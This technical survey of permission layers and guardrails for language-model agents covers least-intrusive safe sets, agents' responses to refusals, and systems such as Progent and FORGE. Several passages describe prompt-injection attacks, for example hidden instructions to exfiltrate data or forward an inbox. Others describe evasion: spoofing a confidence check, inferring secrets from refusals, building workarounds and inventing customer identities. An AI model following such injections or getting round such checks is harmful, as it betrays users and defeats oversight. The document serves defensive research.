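In Gu and Zhu's first example, an agent proposes to enter a side room with probability a, and otherwise to go straight to its goal. Being in the room is safe, but there the agent proposes a forbidden action with probability b. Otherwise it proposes the exit, which leads to the goal. The room could stand for a document in which an attacker has hidden an instruction that the agent tends to follow.

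The largest safe set lets the agent enter, because the layer can refuse the forbidden action as often as necessary. The first call always succeeds. An agent that enters the room then needs 1/(1 − b) more calls on average before it proposes the exit, so the expected number of calls is

1 + a/(1 − b).

A stricter rule closes the room. The agent then stays at the start until it proposes the direct route, which takes on average

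1/(1 − a) calls.

| Probability of trying to enter (a) | Probability of a forbidden proposal in the room (b) | Expected calls with the widest rule | Expected calls with the room closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.625 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 3 | 1.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.99 | 21 | 1.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.999 | 201 | 1.25 |

Closing the room saves calls exactly when b is greater than a. The first formula grows without bound as b approaches 1, while the second does not depend on b, so the ratio of the first to the second has no upper limit.

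Gu and Zhu show that in any state, the largest safe set has the lowest expected cost until the next action or event, because it accepts the most proposals. A stricter rule can therefore save calls only by keeping the agent out of states where it would make many forbidden proposals.

Counting refusals instead of calls can change which rule is better. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.5, the agent makes an average of 1.4 calls under the widest rule and 1.25 under the stricter one, but it averages 0.2 refusals under the widest rule and 0.25 under the stricter one. Entering the room adds an accepted call, which doesn't count as a refusal.

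### A limit on the number of calls

Developers usually limit how long an agent can keep trying. If a run may use at most N calls, the agent fails under the widest rule when it enters the room and then proposes the forbidden action at every remaining call. This has probability

a · b^(N − 1).

With the room closed, the agent fails only if it tries to enter N times in a row, which has probability a^N. For a = 0.2, b = 0.9 and ten calls, the agent fails in 7.7% of runs under the widest rule and in about one in ten million with the room closed. For any fixed number of calls, the failure rate under the widest rule approaches 20% as b approaches 1, because an agent that enters the room almost always fails.

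Coding agents also have limits on refusals. According to Anthropic, Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a similar limit for its coding agent, Codex. A separate agent reviews requests to act outside a restricted environment, and the software interrupts Codex after three denials in a row or ten within the last 50 reviews. In the example with a = 0.2 and b = 0.9, a limit of three refusals in a row would interrupt 14.6% of runs under the widest rule and 0.8% with the room closed.

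### The threshold rule

To find the best rule for a given agent, let J(s) be the lowest expected cost from state s to the end of the run that any safe nonblocking rule can achieve. Let x be an action in the largest safe set, and let s_x be the state it leads to. Gu and Zhu prove that the layer should permit x if

c + J(s_x) ≤ 1 + J(s).

The left side is the expected cost of accepting x, and the right side is the cost of refusing it and waiting for another proposal.

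The rule follows from comparing the cost of a permitted set before and after adding an action. For simplicity, suppose that only the agent acts in state s. Let p(x) be the probability that it proposes x, and p(P) the probability that it proposes something in the permitted set P. The expected cost C of using P in this state then satisfies

C = Σ p(x) · (c + J(s_x)) + (1 − p(P)) · (1 + C),

where the sum covers the actions in P. The last term covers refusals, which cost 1 and leave the agent where it was.

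If we add another action y to P and solve the equation again, the new cost is a weighted average of C and c + J(s_y) − 1, with weights p(P) and p(y). Adding y therefore lowers the cost exactly when c + J(s_y) − 1 is below C. For the best set, C equals J(s), which gives the threshold. Actions exactly at the threshold don't change the cost, and the rule permits them, so it is the widest of the least intrusive rules.

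The values of J depend on one another, so a program has to solve for all states together. Gu and Zhu show that the solution is unique and that a program can find it in time polynomial in the number of states. They also prove that, under their assumptions, a rule that depends on earlier refusals cannot do better.

In the room example with c = 1, a = 0.2 and b = 0.9, the expected number of calls is 10 from the room and 1.25 from the start, so the rule closes the room. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, it is 1.25 from the room and 1.625 from the start, so the room stays open.

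The measure leaves out some of what makes an action useful. Suppose the agent can also read a file at the start, and the state does not record this. With c = 1, reading uses one call and leaves the state unchanged, just as a refusal does, so by this measure a rule that forbids reading is no more intrusive than one that permits it. A real agent might learn something from the file and make better proposals afterwards, but the model can represent this benefit only if the state records what the agent has read.

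The measure also treats all finished states as equally good unless the designer assigns them penalties. In Gu and Zhu's release example, aborting a rollout and publishing a patch both end the task with no penalty. If the designer adds a penalty of more than about 6.3 refusals for an aborted rollout, the threshold rule stops the agent from aborting during a freeze, so the agent has to wait for the freeze to lift.

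### When the estimate of the agent is wrong

The threshold rule requires an estimate of how often the agent proposes each action. A wrong estimate cannot make the rule unsafe, because the rule only removes actions from the largest safe set. If the estimate gives every action in that set a positive probability, the rule also stays nonblocking, because a rule that left the agent unable to finish would have infinite expected cost.

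A wrong estimate can still waste many calls. Suppose the true values in the room example are a = 0.99 and b = 0.01, but the designer estimates them as 0.5 and 0.99. The rule then closes the room, and the agent needs 100 calls on average instead of 2. Gu and Zhu leave limiting this loss to future work. An estimate from ordinary use may also be wrong during an attack, since a hidden instruction can change how often the agent proposes forbidden actions.

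### Whether to run the security scan first

Gu and Zhu apply the rule to their release agent, using the version in which a separate step publishes the rollout. The agent can run the tests and the security scan in either order. Suppose that when the tests have run but the scan has not, the agent has probability h of asking to start the rollout, perhaps because of a hidden instruction to deploy immediately, and otherwise proposes the scan. The layer refuses the rollout because nobody has approved the patch yet.

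Before running either check, the agent proposes the tests or the scan with probability 42.5% each, and something unusable with probability 15%. If it runs the scan first, it then proposes the tests with probability 85%.

If the agent proposes the tests first and the layer accepts, the agent needs 1/(1 − h) further calls on average to propose the scan. If the layer refuses, the agent needs 1/0.425 calls to propose the scan and then 1/0.85 calls to propose the tests, which is about 3.5 in total. Refusing is therefore better if

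1/(1 − h) > 1/0.425 + 1/0.85 = 60/17,

which means h > 43/60, or about 72%. Above this threshold, the least intrusive rule blocks the tests until the scan has run, and a single counter can enforce this order. At or below it, the rule leaves the order free.

The table shows how many refusals the premature requests add to an average run.

| When the agent makes premature requests | Probability h | Added refusals with the widest rule | Added refusals with the threshold rule |
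|---|---|---|---|
| after the tests only | 0.90 | 4.4 | 1.2 |
| after the tests only | 0.98 | 24.4 | 1.2 |
| after either check | 0.90 | 8.8 | 8.8 |

In the last case, both orders lead through a state with frequent premature requests, so fixing the order does not help.

These figures are exact for the model, but Gu and Zhu chose the probabilities for illustration. They also simulated attacks on the release agent, using a script in place of the language model. The script always moved on to the next correct step after a refusal, so it completed every task despite about 1.5 refusals of harmless proposals per run. A real agent might instead repeat the refused call or give up.

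### How real agents respond to refusals

The advantage of the stricter rule depends heavily on how refusals change the agent's behaviour. If the agent in the room example never repeats a refused action, it needs an average of 1 + a + ab calls under the widest rule and 1 + a with the room closed. For a = 0.2 and b = 0.9, these averages are 1.38 and 1.2. The ratio between them never exceeds 1.5, whatever the values of a and b.

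If the agent repeats a refused action forever, the stricter rule, which closes the room, is worse because it refuses the agent earlier. The agent gets stuck as soon as it tries to enter, in 20% of runs. Under the widest rule, it gets stuck only if it enters and proposes the forbidden action, in 18% of runs. The stricter rule is most useful for an agent that keeps making forbidden proposals but eventually tries something else.

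Small models can become more likely to repeat a call after it fails. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested six models with at most 1.7 billion parameters. Recording a failed call and its error message in the transcript raised the average probability of repeating that call, among four candidates, from 6% to 54%. Most of this effect came from the text of the call, since replacing that text with a description of the failure removed 76% of the effect. Telling the model not to repeat the call did not help.

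Deleting the failed attempt from the transcript would most closely match the assumption that the agent's probabilities stay the same. But when Gumaan tried this, exact repeats became 2.6 times as common. The models always chose their most probable output, so the same transcript produced the same call again.

Larger models can also repeat the same call. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) found that Google's Gemini-3-Flash made an identical call more than once in 30–45% of tasks on two benchmarks when it planned one step at a time. It often did so after a call had failed or returned nothing. These were ordinary tool failures, however, and an agent may react differently to a refusal that gives a reason.

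*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) found much less repetition when a layer blocked calls with a warning. The seven models tested, all with at least 26 billion parameters, could get a blocked call through by resending it unchanged, but they did so after only 0.2% to 4.1% of blocks, depending on the type of rule. The layer still recorded about 135,000 violations in 2,520 runs, which suggests that the models often replaced one forbidden call with another.

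Explaining a refusal can make it more useful to the agent, though the measured effect is modest. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) compared a bare refusal with one that named the violated rule and gave a hint. Across five Qwen models on customer-service tasks, the explanations reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719. Agents later met the missing requirement and carried out the action for 9.1% of refused actions, up from 5.5%. Task success rose from 68.9% to 70.9%, which could be due to chance.

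The effect of an explained refusal also varies greatly between models. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) describes a search tool that refused to return results for unanswerable questions and explained why. Three models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, then declined to answer 83.7% of these questions on average, up from 24.4% without the refusal. For the more capable Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, the share rose only from 1.4% to 3.2%. A company therefore cannot assume that a more capable model will respond better to refusals, and it may need to estimate the effect again whenever it changes models.

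*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), the source of the previous section's figure of 94% of unsafe actions blocked, also measured how enforcement affected token use and task completion. With two small open models, adding the enforcement layer multiplied token use by 2.0 to 2.8. Retries account for only part of this increase, which also includes the calls that planned and checked each action. When the layer intervened at least once, agents completed at most 21% of tasks, and almost none of the complex retail tasks. Dantas and colleagues note that nobody has independently replicated the study.

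*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 frontier coding agents on 89 programming tasks, with and without limits on network access, files and administrator rights. The agents were not told about the limits. Under the strictest limits, every agent's completion rate fell, by 7 to 18 percentage points. Costs rose by 16% to 167%.

The agents rarely gave up early. On the 82 tasks that remained solvable, the share of runs that stopped early barely changed, while the share that ran out of time rose from 12.0% to 16.4%. Runs that hit a network restriction averaged 10.5 network denials. Davidovich and colleagues also examined two tasks in detail with one agent. The median cost roughly tripled, almost entirely because the agent built workarounds, such as compiling tools from source code. A refusal can therefore add much more work than one extra call. The threshold rule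 accounts for this only if its model includes the states that such workarounds lead to.

Refusals are much rarer in some everyday use. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that the reviewing agent denied about 7 of every 10,000 actions in an illustrative snapshot of Codex's use inside OpenAI. After a denial with reasons, Codex found an acceptable solution more than half the time. At this denial rate, retries add little to the total work, so the threshold rule would save little in ordinary use. It could save much more when a hidden instruction makes the agent repeat a forbidden proposal.

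None of these experiments compares the widest safe rule with a stricter safe rule for the same agent. But they show that a refusal often changes what an agent proposes next, so fixed probabilities are at best an approximation. According to Gu and Zhu, *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) instead models a layer whose refusals affect later proposals, but it limits only the expected risk. Gu and Zhu's own safety guarantee covers every possible sequence of proposals.

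### Whether to show the agent the permitted set

If the layer shows the permitted set to an agent that respects it, the agent has no reason to make forbidden proposals. In the room example, such an agent needs 1 + a calls on average under the widest rule, or 1.2 when a = 0.2, because it leaves the room at its first attempt. It needs one call if the room is closed. Neither rule causes refusals, so the only remaining disadvantage of the widest rule is the detour through the room.

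Showing a cooperative agent the set thus prevents wasted retries without removing any options. This helps less with an agent that follows an attacker's instructions, because that agent may still propose forbidden actions. The layer would still refuse them, so showing the set does not weaken the safety guarantee for the actions themselves.

Disclosing the set may, however, reveal confidential information. Gu and Zhu point out that even refusals can do this, because an attacker's instruction can make the agent try a protected action, infer something from the refusal and send it out through a later permitted call. Showing the whole set reveals at once what the attacker would otherwise have to learn one proposal at a time. The danger depends on what determines the set. A rule that every release needs approval may be harmless to reveal, but if the available refunds depend on a confidential fraud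 check, the set could reveal the result.

As a compromise, the designer can show the agent which actions are possible in the current state, but not which of them the rule permits. A release agent without an approval would then see that it cannot start a rollout, which could prevent many premature requests. Gu and Zhu note that their cost calculation still applies, because this list does not depend on the permitted-set rule. The designer would have to estimate what the agent proposes when it can see the list, since the list may change its proposals.

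The layer can also disclose restrictions one at a time by giving reasons for each refusal. This works even when a tool's arguments allow too many different calls to list. But a reason may also help the agent find a way around the rule, so when OpenAI returns the reasons for a denial to Codex, it adds an instruction not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround. Codex may continue only with a materially safer alternative. Otherwise it must stop and ask the user.

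## Permitted-action rules in guardrails for language-model agents

Most software that restricts language-model agents today checks each tool call against written rules before the call runs, rather than computing permitted sets from a model of the task. People write the rules or have a language model write them. Developers often call such software a guardrail. Its permitted set consists of all the calls that pass the check. Guardrails differ in who writes the rules, what information the rules can use and what happens to a call that no rule mentions.

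### Privileges for a single task

*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) applies the principle of least privilege, which gives a program only the access its task requires. An agent that summarises a user's emails does not need to send any, so its policy should leave out the sending tool. Because every task needs a different policy, Progent has a language model write one from the user's request.

In the main example, a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that is in an email. The first policy permits only a search for that email. The list turns out to ask for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's account on the messaging service Slack. The language model therefore proposes adding tools for reading emails, looking up the account and posting messages. When the agent learns that the account is called "alice", the policy limits posting to that account. In Progent's notation, the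 rule looks roughly like this:

```
allow send_slack_msg when { to = "alice" },
  fallback return "Not allowed. Try another way."
```

Each rule in Progent specifies a tool, a condition on its arguments and a fallback for blocked calls. The fallback can return an error message, ask the user or end the run. Rules that forbid a call take precedence over rules that allow it, and Progent blocks every call that no rule allows.

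The model that updates the policy also reads tool results, where an attacker can hide instructions. In the example, one of the emails tells the agent to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Progent therefore compares each proposed policy P′ with the current policy P. If A(P) is the set of calls that P allows, Progent applies P′ automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

A solver can decide whether a new policy P′ allows any call that the previous policy P does not, because the policies are logical conditions on tool names and arguments. If P′ does, the change needs approval, so an attacker who fools the model cannot enlarge the permitted set unnoticed. But the solver compares each policy only with the previous one, not with a safety requirement. It also does not check whether the agent can still finish its task after the set has shrunk.

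On AgentDojo, a benchmark with instructions hidden in emails, web pages and other data, attacks on a GPT-4o agent succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defence and 1.0% with Progent. The agent completed about as many ordinary tasks with Progent as without it. The first policy, without updates, reduced the attack success rate to 2.5%, because the tools the agent needs are often clear from the request. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of tools the task required.

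Progent cannot stop an attack that stays within the task's privileges, such as text that persuades a shopping agent to favour one seller. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that hand-written policies are error-prone and that malicious tool results may lead to looser limits. The solver detects any loosening, but this helps only if whoever approves the changes rejects harmful ones.

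### Triggers, conditions and responses

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, describe a language for rules that intervene in particular situations. One rule covers an agent that can transfer money:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not", so the agent has to wait for the user's confirmation before it transfers money to somebody outside the family. A change in the agent's surroundings or the end of a task can also trigger a rule. Besides requiring confirmation, a rule can stop the agent, carry out a preset action or make the language model reconsider its plan.

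AgentSpec allows every action unless a rule catches it, whereas Progent blocks actions by default. A forgotten rule therefore makes AgentSpec too permissive, and the mistake may stay hidden until the agent does something harmful. In Progent, a forgotten rule makes the guardrail too strict, which is easier to notice because the agent fails at an ordinary task.

A developer or a language model has to write each condition as a small program. For example, a rule that stops a household robot from pouring water onto a laptop uses a list of objects that may get wet, such as houseplants. With hand-written rules, the simulated robot carried out none of the hazardous tasks in ten categories and completed 54.3% of safe tasks, down from 58.6%. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules, 95.6% of interventions were correct, but the rules missed 29% of the hazards.

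### Rules about where data came from

Whether an agent may send an email can depend on what it has read. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, give the example of an agent that summarises a vendor's document. The document contains a hidden instruction to send internal data to an outside address. Their system, FORGE, prevents this with a rule in Datalog, a database language in which rules derive new facts from known ones:

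```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

FORGE denies an action if it sends something outside the company, untrusted data may have influenced it, and it may carry secrets. Other rules label events to determine whether the last two conditions hold. An event is labeled tainted if it is untrusted input or depends, directly or indirectly, on a tainted event. The label for secrets spreads in the same way.

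To apply such rules, FORGE records messages, tool calls and results in a graph that shows which events may have influenced which others. The graph can cover several agents that exchange messages. The graph serves as the state, so the permitted set changes as it grows, although the rules stay the same. The agent may read the vendor's document and an internal file, but after reading both it may not email an outsider. This rule would have allowed the email if the agent had read only the vendor's document.

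A denial overrides a permission, and if the rules produce neither, the operator's default applies. The same record always leads to the same verdict. The guarantee holds if every relevant action passes through the layer, the record is accurate and the policy matches what the user wants. On AgentDojo, FORGE was about as secure as an existing method that tracks information flow, and agents using FORGE completed more tasks.

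FORGE can also translate policies from plain language into Datalog, but the translation may change their meaning. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark in which only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. The error rate for Datalog may differ, but someone should compare the translated rules with the original policy before relying on them.

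### Allow, ask or deny

Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, describe software for running agents on a user's own computer. It answers each proposed call with one of three verdicts: allow it, ask a person or deny it. For a customer-support agent that can draft and send replies, one rule is

D(SendReply) = allow if confidence ≥ 0.9, and deny otherwise.

A reply that the agent is not permitted to send can remain a draft for a person to review. This rule's weakness is that the model supplies the confidence value as an argument. An overconfident model, or one following an attacker's instructions, can pass the check by reporting 0.95. A condition on the recipient or the type of complaint would be harder to get around if the layer took this information from the company's own records.

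Agentao applies its rules in a fixed order:

1. It denies calls that its built-in checks classify as unsafe.
2. In read-only mode, it denies every call that could change something.
3. It applies any restrictions for the current run.
4. It applies the rules of the host application, and the first match decides.
5. It applies the rules of the current permission mode, again using the first match.
6. If nothing has matched, it asks a person if the tool requires confirmation, and otherwise allows the call.

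The order affects the permitted set. In the procedure Jin and colleagues describe, a host rule that allows all file edits would override a permission mode that forbids them, except in read-only mode. They state that Agentao has no formal safety guarantee, and they have not measured how well it works.

| System | Who writes the rules | When the permitted set changes | Calls that no rule mentions | What supports the set |
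|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | a language model for each task; people can add fixed rules | after tool results, with approval for any expansion | blocked | a solver's comparison with the previous set, and benchmark tests |
| AgentSpec | developers or a language model | when a condition's result changes or somebody edits the rules | allowed | benchmark tests |
| FORGE | users, in Datalog or plain language | as the record of events grows | the operator's default | a guarantee that verdicts follow the rules, and benchmark tests |
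| Agentao | users and developers of the host application | with the permission mode, the run and the state | allowed unless the tool requires confirmation | example applications |

Dräger and colleagues call rules sound if every policy that complies with them meets an independent safety requirement. None of the four systems verifies this for its own rules.

### Permission modes and approval fatigue

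A permission mode is a single setting that selects a broad set of permissions. Agentao has four modes. The read-only mode lets the agent search and read. The workspace-write mode also permits controlled edits within a project, prompts a person about broad commands and network access, and denies destructive commands. The full-access mode permits ordinary actions but keeps the checks for high-risk ones. The plan mode permits inspection and planning, but no changes to files or stored memory.

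Allowlists and sandboxes are two other ways to define a permitted set. An allowlist contains commands that the agent may run without asking the user. Allowlists work poorly for commands that run other code. For example, a command that runs a project's tests executes whatever the test files contain, and the agent may have just written those files. A sandbox instead restricts which files and network addresses a program can reach, whatever its code does. The layer can then permit many commands inside the sandbox without examining each one.

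OpenAI's Codex uses this approach, so its reviewing agent only has to assess requests to act outside the sandbox. Claude Code now uses an automatic mode by default instead of asking the user before each command or edit.

One reason to ask less often is approval fatigue, the tendency to approve requests without reading them when there are many. The earlier figure that Claude Code's users approve 97% of prompts is consistent with approval fatigue but does not prove it. Suppose one of 100 prompts is dangerous. A careful user who rejects that prompt and two others approves 97%. A careless user who rejects three prompts at random also approves 97%, but catches the dangerous one only 3% of the time. To tell these users apart, a developer would have to include some requests known to be dangerous and count how many of them each user rejects.

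An automatic reviewer's denial rate has the same limitation. The low denial rate in Codex, for example, does not show how many dangerous actions the reviewing agent allowed or how many of its denials were mistaken.

Progent asks the user fewer questions by requesting approval only when a policy update would expand the permitted set, which happened in 6% of updates on AgentDojo. No attacks succeeded when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, and 1.0% succeeded when the system approved every expansion automatically, as a careless user might. Careless approval did little damage on this benchmark because the policies still blocked most attacks, whereas with a permission prompt for every command, the user's answer may be the only protection.

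### When blocking raises task success

A guardrail can help an agent complete its task by blocking an action that would make the task fail. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested this on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a successor to the τ-bench benchmark. The tools in these tasks carry out any well-formed request, even one that the airline's written policy forbids, so an agent can cancel an ineligible ticket without receiving an error. In 78% of a GPT-4o-mini agent's failures, the database ended in the wrong state although no tool had reported an error.

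Reddy and colleagues added four checks, which they call gates. Each gate is a short program that reads the proposed call and the database and allows or rejects the call. The gates reject ineligible cancellations, baggage changes that break the rules, changes to the number of passengers, and changes to records that the agent has not read. When a gate rejects a call, the agent receives the reason and can try something else.

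With the gates, the agent's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs. In a repetition with three times as many runs, it rose from 30.8% to 43.1%. The share of tasks the agent solved in all five runs rose from 8% to 26%. Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which a gate rejected something, where the success rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 tasks, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be due to chance. A GPT-5.2 agent improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but nobody has repeated that test.

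The gates varied greatly in quality. Reddy and colleagues compared each rejected call with a correct solution of the task. All 161 rejections by the cancellation gate were right, but only 2 of the 42 by the baggage gate were. The cancellation gate was the only one whose removal lowered the success rate. In one task, a customer gives false information to obtain a forbidden cancellation. Agents with the gate solved this task in all 16 runs, while agents without it solved it at most once in 16, because the gate relied on the database rather than the customer's story.

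The results have two main limits. Reddy and colleagues wrote the gates from the airline's policy but evaluated them on the same tasks they had used to develop them. They also did not test whether the reasons given for rejections helped more than the blocking itself. In the retail part of the benchmark, where the tools already enforce most rules, success fell from 62.5% to 57.8% with the gates. The difference could be due to chance, and the gates contained an error that blocked some corrected calls.

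*Think Before You Act* (2026) tested a related system, JevAct, with more recent models. JevAct combines programs that check database facts with a model that estimates how likely the answer to a yes-or-no question about the conversation is to be "yes". On telephone-support tasks, it also intervenes when an agent is about to give up before completing the required troubleshooting steps. All eight agents improved. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 80.7% of the tasks in all three runs, up from 39.5%, and the stronger Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 74.6% to 82.5%.

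On airline tasks, four of six agents succeeded more consistently with JevAct and two less consistently. Its developers had switched off the check against giving up for these tasks because that check flagged 26% of the handovers in otherwise successful runs. JevAct also lets an agent proceed without another check after one or two rejections, depending on the type of action, so it gives the agent a chance to correct itself but does not strictly enforce a permitted set.

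A coding agent may edit code before it understands the problem. *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer that holds back an edit until the agent has gathered certain evidence, for example by reading the functions that call the code it wants to change. A language model lists the required evidence for each task, and a program checks the agent's log for it. On 500 real software problems, two models in two coding agents each solved 4.8 to 11.8 percentage points more problems with this layer. They also used 1.4% to 12.1% fewer tokens, apparently because they put less effort into unsupported edits.

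### The study behind the 94% figure

The much less encouraging result quoted earlier, that a layer blocked 94% of unsafe actions while agents safely completed fewer than 5% of tasks in most settings, comes from Sah and colleagues. Their paper gives a different picture from the short version. The figure of 94.1% applies to one model, GPT-OSS-20B, on retail tasks. More importantly, safe completion was just as rare without the layer:

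| Model and tasks | Completed without the layer | Completed safely without the layer | Completed with the layer | Completed safely with the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The layer therefore did not cause the low rate of safe completion, although it did not raise that rate much. Nearly all of GPT-OSS-20B's successful retail runs still contained at least one violation that the layer must have missed, so the 94.1% cannot mean that the layer stopped almost all the violations found in the later audit.

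In most of these violations, the agent invented an identity instead of finding out who the customer was. In one run, a customer did not want to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The tool accepted this, and the agent completed the task. Invented data of this kind accounted for more than 90% of GPT-OSS-20B's violations in retail.

The oversight layer was poorly suited to finding them because the same language model that acted as the agent also judged the proposed calls, working from the text of the conversation. Sah and colleagues recommend a program that rejects any identifier that has not appeared in an earlier tool result, but they did not test one. FORGE's record of where data came from could support a similar rule, but the rule would also have to accept details that the customer supplied.

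After three rejections in a row, the layer accepted the agent's last proposal, even if it was unsafe. This happened in fewer than 1.5% of the runs with a layer, so it does not explain the result. Allowing more attempts would probably not have helped, because the agents that reached the limit received the same objection all three times.

### Constraints learned from failures

*MetaAct* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives its rules from an agent's own experience. In ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science experiments, an agent measuring a temperature must select the thermometer before it selects the object. The wrong order can end the task immediately. MetaAct gives a language model records of failed and successful attempts, and the model fills in one of six rule templates. One template requires a certain kind of action to come before another, and another blocks an immediate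 repetition that has no effect. Fixed software then turns the completed template into a check.

Before MetaAct uses a new rule, it replays old records to see what the rule would have blocked. It accepts the rule only if it would have

- blocked something in at least 30% of the failed attempts,
- blocked at most 15% of the actions that had an effect, counted over successful attempts and the better failed ones, and
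- blocked at most 10% of all actions in successful attempts.

On records that MetaAct had not used to choose the rules, 6.5% of the rules the filter accepted did harm by blocking useful actions, compared with 23.1% of those it rejected.

Zhao and colleagues then compared enforcing the rules with only stating them in the prompt. Without enforcement, 70% of attempts in ScienceWorld broke a rule, whether or not the prompt stated the rules. Enforcement reduced this to 0% and raised the average score by about 10 points out of 100. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, violations fell from 40% to 1% and the score rose by 8 points. The fall in violations was partly guaranteed, because the study used the same rules to block actions and to count violations. The higher scores are better evidence that the rules were useful.

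In a further test with GPT-4.1-mini, showing an error message without blocking the action raised the ScienceWorld score by 5.7 points, while blocking the action and showing a message raised it by 8.6. The message therefore accounts for much of the benefit, but only blocking ended the violations.

Unsuitable rules can make an agent far less successful than having no rules. Zhao and colleagues also tested AgentSpec with rules written by a language model. The agent succeeded on 34% of simulated household tasks, compared with 80% to 85% for simple agents without a guardrail, and it never succeeded in the online shop. A competitor ran this test, and the AgentSpec rules had not gone through MetaAct's replay filter. The test still shows that the same enforcement software can protect an agent or prevent it from completing tasks, depending on the rules.

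### Why the results differ

The effect of a block on task success depends on what would have happened without it and on what the agent does next. Suppose a layer blocks one call in a run. Let q be the probability that the call would have ruined the task. If the call was harmless, the agent would have completed the task with probability s. After the block, it completes the task with probability r. The block then changes the probability of success by

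r − (1 − q) · s.

With r = 0.3 and s = 0.8, blocking a call that is certain to be ruinous raises the probability of success by 30 percentage points. If only 5% of the blocked calls are ruinous, as with the baggage gate, blocking lowers that probability by 46 points. The layer helps only if q, the share of blocked calls that are ruinous, is above 62.5%.

The cancellation gate did well because q was close to 1. A forbidden cancellation left the database in the wrong state, so blocking it could not make the agent's result worse. In ScienceWorld, selecting the wrong object could end the task, and the permitted alternative was obvious. The coding agents could also easily read more code and then propose the edit again.

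In the experiment by Sah and colleagues, the unsafe action often led to success. An agent that invented a customer's identity could still change the right order, so blocking this action could not raise ordinary success. Blocking it could raise only safe success, and only if the agent then found a proper way to identify the customer. The agents rarely did, and after safety rejections GPT-OSS-20B completed 8 of 25 airline runs and none of 3 retail runs.

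Even a perfect rule cannot ensure that the agent finds an alternative to a blocked action. In one airline task, Reddy and colleagues' gates repeatedly rejected the same kind of call, and the agent failed all five runs because it kept trying. A useful message can help. For example, when an agent tries to give up, JevAct tells it which troubleshooting steps remain.

### Guardrails and synthesised supervisors

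In control theory, a maximally permissive supervisor allows every action that cannot lead to a violation, whereas Progent follows the principle of least privilege and is meant to allow only what the task needs. The difference arises from how much the designer knows. If the requirements list everything that must not happen, extra options do no harm and may be useful. No such list exists for a personal assistant with access to email and a bank account, so a tool call that the task does not require is suspicious in itself.

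Synthesised supervisors also take later steps into account, while most guardrails check only the current call and the record so far. Suppose an agent has to read a supplier's offer, look up prices in a confidential file and email the supplier an answer. FORGE's example rule permits both reading steps but then denies the email, because untrusted and secret data may have influenced it. This leaves the agent unable to finish the task. The procedure for computing the largest safe set would show before the agent started that reading both documents leaves no way to finish. The company would then have to add an approval step or change the rule.

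Progent has a similar gap. It automatically applies every reduction of the permitted set, even one that removes the only way to finish the task. An attacker who cannot enlarge the set might therefore still stop the agent's work with text that leads the language model to remove a necessary tool.

Unlike guardrails, supervisors need a model of everything that may happen. Gu and Zhu's model of a release process has 32 states, but nobody can list the states of an agent that reads arbitrary emails and writes its own programs. Guardrails can check exact recipients, amounts and file names, and they can be adapted to a new task within seconds. Guardrail developers have also tested them with real language models, whereas Gu and Zhu used a script in place of the model in their simulated attacks.

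The two approaches also differ in their evidence. MetaAct's replay can show that a rule would have blocked a useful action, but not what the agent would have done next, because the record continues as if the action had gone ahead. A supervisor's proof covers every possible continuation, but only within its model, and a single wrongly labelled event can make the proof worthless.

Where part of a task follows a fixed process, a company can combine a computed safe set with rules like those of Progent or FORGE. For a release agent, it could model approvals, freezes and rollouts, and compute the largest safe set for these steps. The rules could restrict which files the agent reads and whom it messages. A call would run only if both layers permitted it. The combination would keep the safety guarantee for releases, but the company would have to check again that the agent can still finish its task.

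## What permission for each action does not guarantee

An agent can cause harm using only permitted calls, even when both a computed safe set and a guardrail must permit each call. A release agent might use one approval for two releases, or publish an approved patch that contains a backdoor. The pattern of an agent's messages might reveal a secret that no single message contains. The layer's model of the system might also be wrong.

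### Approvals that can be used more than once

A layer can set a flag when a person approves a release and permit a commit whenever the flag is set. This rule does not stop the agent from committing twice on one approval.

The counter of unused approvals that Gu and Zhu use for deployments rules out such reuse, because each execution spends one approval. If U₀ is the number of unused approvals at the start, A the number that people have given since, and E the number of executions, then

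E ≤ U₀ + A.

If the agent starts without approvals, every execution needs its own approval. A finite automaton cannot enforce this rule for an unlimited number of approvals. It has only finitely many states, so for some m < n it reaches the same state after m approvals as after n. It then treats n executions the same way in both cases, although m approvals are too few. The layer therefore needs a counter or a fixed maximum on unused approvals.

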